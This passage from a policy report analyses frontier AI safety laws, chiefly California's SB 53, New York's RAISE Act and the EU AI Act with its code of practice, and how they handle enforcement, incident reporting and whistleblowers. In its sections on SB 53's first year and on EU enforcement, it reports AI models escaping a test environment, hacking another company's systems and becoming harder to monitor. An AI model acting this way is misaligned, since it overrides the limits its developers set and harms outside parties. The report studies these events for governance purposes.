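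Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large developers. Smaller developers must still publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents, but the act sets fines only for large developers. A company that has raised billions of dollars from investors but has no product to sell counts as a smaller developer, however capable its model.

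The act deals only with "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage, and harms from separate incidents can't be added together to reach the threshold.

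### What a large developer must do

The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which it considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased model weights, and the risks of using its own models internally. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

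With each new model, the company publishes a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card, the technical document that most developers already release with a model, satisfies this duty. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, the company also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use. This duty covers an important gap, because companies usually run their most capable models internally before outsiders have access to them, as *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) points out.

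Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
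- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a company's compliance with its framework, unless they are reasonable and made in good faith. This goes further than federal consumer law, which normally allows no fine for a first deception of this kind.

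Only the attorney general can bring a case, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. The act doesn't define what counts as a single violation, so if a company skipped the same promised test on five models, a court would have to decide whether that was one violation or five.

SB 53 creates no inspectors, so the state depends on employees to learn of hidden violations. The act prohibits a developer from punishing a "covered employee" who reports a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If a covered employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it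 would have dismissed them anyway.

However, the definition of a covered employee includes only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. An engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may well fall outside the definition. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation of law, such as a developer's breach of its safety framework, but it offers less protection for reporting a danger that breaks no rule.

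### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version prohibited large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which repeals the original text and takes most of its wording from California's law. The two laws share the same computing and revenue thresholds, the same ten subjects and the same definition of a critical safety incident. Their main differences are below.

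| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Framework | Describes how the company "approaches" each subject | Describes "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe an incident occurred |
| Summaries of internal risk | Quarterly, or on a reasonable schedule the company picks | Quarterly, or on a schedule the state office agrees to |
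| Whistleblowers | Protection for covered employees | No provision |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Responsible body | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| New requirements | Mostly need an act of the legislature | The office can write rules |

New York's law also creates a register of developers. A large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a statement of its ownership and contacts, which it must renew every two years. This is much weaker than a licence, since the act doesn't let the office reject a developer because its model is dangerous, and the penalty for failing to file is only $1,000 a day. But large developers must pay the office's running costs, which should protect it from the kind of budget trouble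 the federal testing centre has had.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, goes further than the California and New York laws by requiring an independent third party to audit developers' safety practices. Dunne (2026) reports in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that no other US jurisdiction requires this. The state's emergency management and homeland security agency administers the law in consultation with the attorney general, according to KPMG's comparison of the three laws. Similar bills were pending in Michigan and Massachusetts in June.

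An earlier version of California's SB 53 would also have made developers undergo annual outside audits of whether they followed their own protocols, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, reports that legislators added the duty in July 2025 and removed it from the final text, and that New York dropped its own version after fierce opposition. Both states now ask companies only to disclose whether they used outside assessors.

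Six leading developers then promised the White House in September 2026 that they would hire auditors. This voluntary commitment is stricter on audits than two of the three binding laws. That fits Raustiala's idea that governments trade off legal force against strict content, although a state legislature doesn't need companies' consent, and Illinois passed a binding law that requires audits. A simpler explanation, from CSIS's comparison, is that the bills that became law were mostly modest ones that followed existing industry practice.

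### Making a company keep its own promise

The central idea of all three laws is that the company writes the rule and the state enforces it. For example, a developer's framework might say that it will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and that it won't release a model that fails until it has added certain safeguards. Before 2026, a developer that skipped the tests risked little more than criticism. California's attorney general can now sue it for failing to comply with its own framework, even if no one was hurt.

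Unlike other kinds of regulation, this approach doesn't require legislators to know which test will be useful in two years, because the company can adopt a better one without a vote. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. In terms of the waiting model, this flexibility makes an early law less likely to be badly wrong. A company can also expect its large rivals to face a penalty for ignoring their frameworks, which should make it a little easier to keep its own.

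However, the law doesn't set any minimum for what a company promises. The bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", according to a later analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), and only makes developers explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. A company that promises ten named tests and runs nine has broken the law, while one that promises "appropriate testing" and runs three probably hasn't. The law therefore gives lawyers a reason to make frameworks vaguer, and the most careful companies take on the most legal risk. New York's demand for detail should help if its new office is willing to reject documents that lack it.

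A company can also loosen its framework by changing the text, publishing the new version with a reason within 30 days, and complying with that version instead. SB 53 doesn't specify what counts as a good reason, or which version binds the company between the change and its publication. A court might well hold the company to the version already published.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's SB 53 and kept its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped the policy's promise to pause. The attorney general could have argued that the policy was also a framework under the act, since it fits the act's definition of documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk. But winning that argument would have achieved little, because Anthropic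 had published and explained the change.

The duty to justify a change may still have some value because it forces a company to put its reasons on record. If the company blames competitors, as Anthropic did, legislators gain evidence for a rule that binds everyone. The Future of Life Institute recently warned that many of the companies building frontier models were quietly walking back their safety commitments, according to KQED. SB 53 can make those retreats more public.

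The last weakness is verification. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law offers no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Audits like those in Illinois are the obvious remedy. Outside certification did little to reduce accidents in the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, but no law backed the certifiers' findings. An auditor's report that an AI developer ignored its own framework could be used as evidence in court.

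### The first year in California

Most of what the public can see under SB 53 existed before the law. According to the act's findings, the major developers had already made it normal to publish frameworks, and according to a Brookings article, much of the law turns practices that large companies already claimed to follow into legal duties. Most of the Seoul signatories had a framework by late 2025. A framework on a company's website in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that the law works, especially as the EU's rules push the same companies towards similar documents.

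SB 53's effect should show up in the duties it added, which are quarterly summaries of internal risk, incident reports and the internal channel for whistleblowers. Outsiders can see almost none of this. The summaries and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to report on incidents until 1 January 2027, when it must give the legislature and the governor anonymised totals. SB 53 produces nothing comparable to the emissions reports that revealed Responsible Care's failure, so even a good study might not show whether the law changed anything.

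Legislators seem to have had little more information. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, held a hearing on 10 August 2026. "It's unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53," she said, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

An early dispute suggested that breaches of SB 53 would be hard to prove. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model a high risk for hacking, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required extra safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI, which had written the framework and could revise it, read this requirement as covering only models that could also work alone for long periods, and maintained that it had complied.

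The August hearing concerned a more serious event, in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the committee that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Unauthorised access by Anthropic's and Meta's models, which those companies disclosed later, did not qualify for a report either.

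Arnold and Llerena had predicted this result in July. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require injury, death or damage on a huge scale, and the breach caused none of these. The fourth requires that a model deceive its developer, outside a test meant to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The breach arguably met the first two conditions but probably not the last. Arnold and Llerena also object that a company often can't judge whether an incident qualifies until it has investigated, although reports are meant to prompt investigations. Even a full report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether internal use was involved.

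The office replied that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. This is a fair description of the text, but such a law leaves the state without early warnings. If companies must report only after people are hurt or a model has clearly become more dangerous, officials will usually know about the incident already.

It is also hard to credit the law with the caution companies did show. In August OpenAI disclosed that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached a critical threshold for hacking, and it paused some internal work on the model until its security was stronger, according to Fortune (2026). A company that ignored such a threshold in its framework could now face a lawsuit, so SB 53 may have played a part. But OpenAI had just had a very public failure with the same kind of risk, which would have been reason enough to pause without the law.

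California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has been more active than the reporting system. He opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued the company, alleging that its lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

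Bonta could have investigated without SB 53. When he cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement that provided for an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to a *Politico* story summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). He also said he was watching whether the wider industry obeyed the state's older, more general laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. The events of 2026 are therefore good evidence that a determined official with legal powers can act against a frontier developer, but much weaker evidence that a transparency law made this possible.

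### How the laws keep up

After the breach, a spokesperson for Governor Gavin Newsom defended SB 53 as "designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider whether a company can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can check this. The required review does not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, which the breach did not meet.

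The department can only advise. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, an earlier draft gave the attorney general power to write rules, but the final version replaced this with recommendations to the legislature. The main exception is that the Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal reporting standard in place of the state's if it is at least as strict.

New York's office has more discretion because it can adopt rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements, such as more information after an incident. Arnold and Llerena argue that this kind of power is essential because nobody can list in advance the events regulators will most want to hear about. The office could probably ask for reports of near misses without new legislation, though a developer might argue in court that the legislature had already decided which incidents count.

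Legislatures can move faster than critics of statute often assume. Lawmakers introduced a full replacement for the text of New York's RAISE Act on 6 January 2026, and Hochul signed it 80 days later, on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note from the law firm Wiley. But the governor had already negotiated the change, and it mostly moved the act closer to California's. A proposal to make the law stricter would probably meet more resistance. About 18 months will have passed between the legislature's first vote and the date the law takes effect.

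Eighteen months is still shorter than the three years in the earlier example of acting now or waiting. With the same invented figures, waiting to learn more would save $90 million (0.3 × $200 million × 1.5), while the two-year delay would cause $200 million of harm. If amendments take about eighteen months, the case for passing a law early and correcting it is considerably stronger.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends SB 53 on similar grounds. The report presents the law mainly as a way to produce evidence for better legislation, and accepts that California needs stronger outside evaluation and fuller information about serious incidents. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the Office of Emergency Services. The report's argument depends on the evidence reaching people who can use it, and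 the breach suggests that the most useful evidence may never be reported.

The laws' sponsors responded to the breach by calling for voluntary action. The New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), dated 3 September, came from Scott Wiener of California, Alex Bores of New York and Daniel Didech of Illinois. They called the models' behaviour "a warning shot to us all" and urged the leading companies to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Mission Local reported that they also wanted frontier companies to slow development.

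The people who had done most to pass binding laws turned to soft law in an emergency. Companies could sign a pact within weeks, and it could cover developers in every state, while a new bill would have to wait for three legislatures. But the sponsors had nothing to offer companies in return, and their request wouldn't protect a joint slowdown from a federal antitrust suit. The White House accord later that month contained no agreement to slow down.

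OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed Wiener's stricter bill in 2024, has since called publicly for SB 53 to be strengthened. At the start of December, Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker announced their own bill, which would enact "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). Becker also promises more transparency and accountability in *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*. Unless two-thirds of each chamber agree to treat it as urgent, a bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect on 1 January 2028, more than 17 months after OpenAI disclosed the breach.

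## The EU AI Act and its voluntary code of practice

The American laws let each developer write the safety rules that the state then enforces. The European Union's AI Act sets the duties itself, in broad terms, and a separate code of practice explains in detail how a company can meet them. The duties bind every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, but signing the code is optional. If this works, it should combine the credibility of a statute with the flexibility of soft law.

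### Binding duties and an optional code

Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give the necessary information to businesses that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of each model's training data. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirements unless the model poses a "systemic risk".

Systemic risk refers to large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Providers of these models must test them (including by attacking them to find weaknesses), assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

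Under *Article 51*, as reproduced by the European Commission, the EU's executive, a model falls into this group by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of 60 independent experts. It considers factors such as the model's size, the quality of its training data and the number of registered users, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. This power could bring in models from efficient developers such as China's DeepSeek, whose V3 model took about a third of the threshold number of operations to train, by outside estimates.

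The European Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a regulation that it writes under a power granted by the legislature. Parliament or the member states can block the change within a few months. *Recital 111*, part of the AI Act's preamble, describes the threshold as initial and provides for adjustments as algorithms and hardware improve. By mid-2025, before the duties had started to apply, the research group Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 models above the threshold.

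The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter concerns only models with systemic risk. Its signatories promise to:

- write a safety framework, give it to the Commission's AI Office and review it at least once a year
- assess every such model for four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation
- define in advance the capabilities at which each danger becomes unacceptable, and go ahead with development, release or use only if the risk is acceptable
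- bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is comparable to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find qualified people
- protect model weights against outside thieves and disloyal staff
- send the AI Office a report on each model, normally by the day of release
- report serious incidents by fixed deadlines, such as two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death

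Most of the voluntary frameworks that SaferAI graded in 2025 named no capability at which the company would stop. The code requires signatories to name one and to give officials the full documents. They have to publish only summaries, and only where publication helps reduce the risk.

A company that doesn't sign must show "alternative adequate means" of meeting the same duties. The Commission has suggested that such a company compare its own measures with the code's and explain the differences, and has warned that the company may receive more requests for information. Signing doesn't prove compliance, but the Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

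The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The fixed amount is higher for companies with turnover below €500 million. A start-up with sales of €100 million could be fined 15% of them, which partly answers the worry that a percentage alone barely deters a young company with a powerful model. Refusing to answer a request for information is itself an offence (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The AI Office can also demand access to a model, order safety measures and, in serious cases, ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

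### How general-purpose models changed the law

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. A program that ranked job applicants would face strict requirements as a "high-risk" system, while a spam filter would face almost none. A general-purpose model can do both jobs and has no single intended purpose, so it did not fit the proposal's categories.

In December 2022, less than a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the member states' governments agreed to propose extending some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems and leaving the details to the Commission. Parliament's version of June 2023 instead put duties directly on the developers of "foundation models", then the usual name for general-purpose models. That November, France, Germany and Italy objected and proposed codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. France and Germany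 each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively.

In the deal of December 2023, Parliament got binding duties and the governments got a code that companies would help to write. Negotiators had to add a chapter on models to a law about systems, create a category for models with systemic risk, and put the Commission rather than national regulators in charge. Algolia's *Article 52a* reproduces an earlier text of the rule that is now Article 51. Drafters use numbers like 52a to insert a new article between two existing ones.

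| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| December 2022 | Member states agree on their position |
| June 2023 | Parliament adds duties for foundation models |
| December 2023 | Negotiators reach a deal |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | Independent experts publish the final code |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on general-purpose models start to apply |
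| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus |
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus enters into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can investigate and fine model providers |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models already on sale before August 2025 |

More than five years passed between the proposal and the power to fine. The strongest argument for waiting is that the 2021 text, if passed quickly, would have largely missed the most important new kind of AI. But legislators needed only about a year after ChatGPT to write and agree on a replacement. They also seem to have learned from the episode, because they left the choice of tests to the code instead of writing it into the Act.

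### Who signed the code and who refused

Thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. The companies had good reason to cooperate, because if no adequate code was finished by August 2025, the Act already allowed the Commission to impose common rules without new legislation.

The European Commission published the first list of signatories on 1 August 2025. It had more than two dozen names, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Cohere, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, but no Chinese developer. The Commission says that "most of the relevant providers" have signed and are implementing the code.

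Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's duties on copyright and transparency. It called other parts of the code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and considered the copyright rules an overreach. Google signed, but warned that the Act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe.

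Safety was therefore not the main obstacle, at least for xAI. Copyright rules affect the data that every model needs, and a company that accepts them may weaken its position in lawsuits by publishers and authors. Putting three subjects into one voluntary document probably lost the Commission a full signature, although letting companies sign by chapter secured a partial one.

Meta and xAI later signed the Joint Commitment at the White House. Meta's record fits the idea that companies sign vague promises more readily than detailed ones. Refusing the code can achieve little, since the statutory duties still apply.

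### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amending the Act before much of it applied. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies needed to comply. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, had also called for a two-year pause that would have included the rules for general-purpose models. A week later, Mistral announced that it would sign the code.

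Negotiators hoped for a deal in late April 2026 but missed that date because they disagreed about products that EU safety law already regulates (Mondaq, *Digital Omnibus on AI*). Parliament adopted the text on 16 June (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amendments took effect six days before the original deadline. They were the first since the Act's adoption in June 2024, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

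The EU AI Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and moved those for AI inside regulated products to 2 August 2028 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*). It also lightened the requirements for some kinds of business (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). But it added one stricter rule, a ban from 2 December 2026 on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content of people who haven't consented. The Commission's proposal had not included this ban.

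The timetable for the duties on general-purpose models did not change. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the proposed delay did not affect the Commission's powers over model providers. The AI Office now also supervises AI systems whose provider built the underlying model, such as a chatbot from the company that trained its model. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* describes this as an expansion of the office's enforcement powers.

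The omnibus went from proposal to law in 250 days. The code, which was meant to be the flexible part, took 283 days from its drafters' first meeting to publication and was ten weeks late. Amending a law is easier than writing a long code from scratch, and the approaching deadline put unusual pressure on the legislators. Still, the comparison is evidence against the assumption that statutes are slow to change and soft law is quick. In the waiting model, an amendment this quick strengthens the case for acting early even more than New York's eighteen months did.

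Amending the law quickly gave the legislature flexibility but reduced its credibility. A company that spent money preparing for August 2026 was worse off than one that did nothing and counted on a delay, and companies may remember this when the next deadline approaches.

The high-risk rules also depended on soft law, in the form of technical standards, and were delayed because the standards were late. The duties on models started on time, partly because the code was only ten weeks late and partly because the Commission could have filled the gap itself. A statute that leaves its details to others therefore needs a fallback in case they don't produce them.

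### Enforcement since August 2026

For a year, the duties on model providers were binding but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The AI Office relied instead on "technical compliance dialogues", in which its staff discuss a provider's practices and ask for improvements. The office still prefers to start with these and use its formal powers only if the talks fail.

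Compliance was uneven that year. Many developers published only sketchy summaries of their training data or none at all, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Stan reports that the Commission also needed months of talks before Anthropic agreed in June 2026 to give it access to Mythos.

By 31 July, the Commission was already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about hacking by their models, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On 24 August, three weeks after gaining its powers, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office had been very cooperative until then, and that providers of models with systemic risk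 received additional questions about their extra duties.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the questions covered protecting models from theft by people or AI, the access developers give outside evaluators, and the monitoring of models after release. Separately, the office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules, choosing those that had not published the training-data form or had ignored informal inquiries. A company that ignores a formal request gets another one and then risks a fine.

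Virkkunen would not name the developers that received the safety questions, but she said the Commission had left out some others because it had talked closely with them in recent months. This suggests that cooperative companies face lighter oversight, as the Commission had promised the code's signatories, although outsiders can't check whether the companies it left out had signed.

In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the office considered them insufficient, according to Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), which summarizes Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which parts of the EU they affected and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked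 about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that the Commission may open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission has therefore not announced a fine, a compulsory evaluation or a recall.

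A formal case would be hard to bring because the Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Lawyers told Euronews that the incidents therefore fall outside the Act. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could instead treat them as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Both companies signed the code, which covers development and internal use, but a voluntary code can't give the Commission a power to fine that it lacks under the Act. If the lawyers are right, the EU's binding duties are weakest inside the laboratories, where companies keep their most capable models.

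### Credibility and easy revision

The combination of the Act and its code has so far produced more credible commitments than a voluntary code would have alone. In February 2026, Anthropic could withdraw its promise to pause without a legal penalty. A signatory that abandoned the EU code would still owe the statutory duties and would have to convince the AI Office that its new approach met them. Its large rivals would face the same penalty for breaching those duties.

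The year without enforcement is the best evidence that the threat of punishment matters. Companies left some of their binding duties undone while nobody could punish them, much as members of treaties without sanctions do. Better answers to the Commission's formal requests would strengthen the case, but the Commission hasn't published the replies. Any improvement would also be hard to attribute to enforcement alone, because the summer's incidents would have made the companies more careful anyway.

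Meta's objection that the code goes beyond the Act also raises a question of democratic control. No legislature voted on the code's contents, but it can influence companies that never signed it because the Commission uses it as its yardstick. The objection has some force, particularly if the code grows stricter over time. But the Act requires providers to reduce systemic risks even without the code, and a company facing only that broad standard would know much less about what officials expected. A company that refuses to sign can also defend its own method in court.

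Critics on the other side worry that companies had too much influence. Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, complained in 2025 that model providers had their own workshops with the drafters, while most other participants could do little more than submit comments. Three AI policy groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, focused on enforcement in an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026. According to Uuk's summary, they want the Commission to use all its powers, including removing models from the market. They also warn that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask for the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

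This seems the more serious criticism, since large fines deter little if officials can't detect breaches. Only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety shortly before its powers took effect (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). That is fewer than half the technical staff of Britain's institute, which can't issue fines. A Pour Demain report that Lawfare cites recommends having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

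The case for easy revision is weaker. The AI Office can encourage changes to the code without a vote, and it plans to review the text at least every two years. That is faster than most legislation but much slower than Anthropic's five new versions in under five months. Companies would also have to sign any new version. If the Commission made the code much stricter, companies that accepted the first version could refuse the second and rely on their own methods, so the code is easiest to revise in ways its signatories already accept.

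## What governments have chosen and why bills stall

The European Union has set binding duties for frontier AI, and California, New York and Illinois have passed narrower laws. Most other governments have no such laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, as of 30 July 2026. None of the twenty has a frontier developer of its own, so the study excludes the United States and China. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere don't count as frontier developers because outside estimates put their models below California's computing threshold.

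### Twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues coded individual provisions in four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating models, prohibiting dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They also recorded when they confirmed that a jurisdiction had no rule. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions in at least three areas. Eleven cover all four, but only five have more than one provision in each.

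Only 22% of the provisions in the study are in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding texts don't define general-purpose AI, so what they cover tends to be vague. Definitions appear mostly in unenforceable guidance and strategy documents. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction studied legally requires developers to evaluate their models, and almost every body that tests models lacks the power to act on its findings.

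The 22% is a share of provisions, so one article backed by a large fine counts the same as a paragraph in a national strategy. Including strategies, which are never binding, lowers the figure. But the finding about evaluation doesn't depend on the counting method.

These governments also have less choice than the US and Chinese governments. They must deal with models built elsewhere, by companies they "cannot license or tax", in the words of Schwab and colleagues. A small country that made strict demands might lose access to a product. It may also expect to benefit from other countries' laws without passing its own, though scholars disagree about whether it would. Some of those cited by Schwab and colleagues argue that a company can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller safety documents only for Europe. Others reply that the EU code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and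 that making a different version for each market would cost too much.

### South Korea, Japan, Britain and China

South Korea's parliament passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, less than two weeks after impeaching the president. The act took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to identify, assess and reduce risks. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. A company with yearly revenue of $50 billion takes in that much in about 13 seconds. The government also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The act is binding and fairly precise, but it gives companies almost no additional reason to comply.

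Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties. The governing coalition lacked a majority in the lower house when the law passed, and other parties could more easily accept one that imposed few obligations on companies.

Britain's choice of soft law is hard to explain by an inability to pass statutes. Labour has had a large majority in the House of Commons since July 2024, and that month it promised binding requirements for the developers of the most powerful models. But on 30 November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham wanted nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated these principles should come before a dedicated British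 AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September.

A British law would apply mostly to American companies, and Britain's testing institute depends on their goodwill and Washington's for access to models. The government probably expects an early statute to put that access at risk. If so, its reason for delaying is closer to the sovereignty and bargaining problems described in theories of treaties than to any difficulty with Parliament.

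China has moved fastest to binding rules. Regulators published draft rules on generative AI services in April 2023 and brought the final version into force that August. Providers of public services that can influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The speed shows how quickly a government with few domestic checks can act, but the rules concern political content much more than catastrophic risk, so they are little evidence of how well China controls its most capable models.

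### California's first attempt

California's SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, was the first serious attempt at a frontier AI statute in the United States. It covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations in training and cost over $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, be able to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. Both chambers passed it by large margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

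Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by size and cost, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because a smaller, specialised model might be just as dangerous. He also argued against the statute by pointing out that the US AI Safety Institute, a soft-law institution, was already developing guidance on national security risks.

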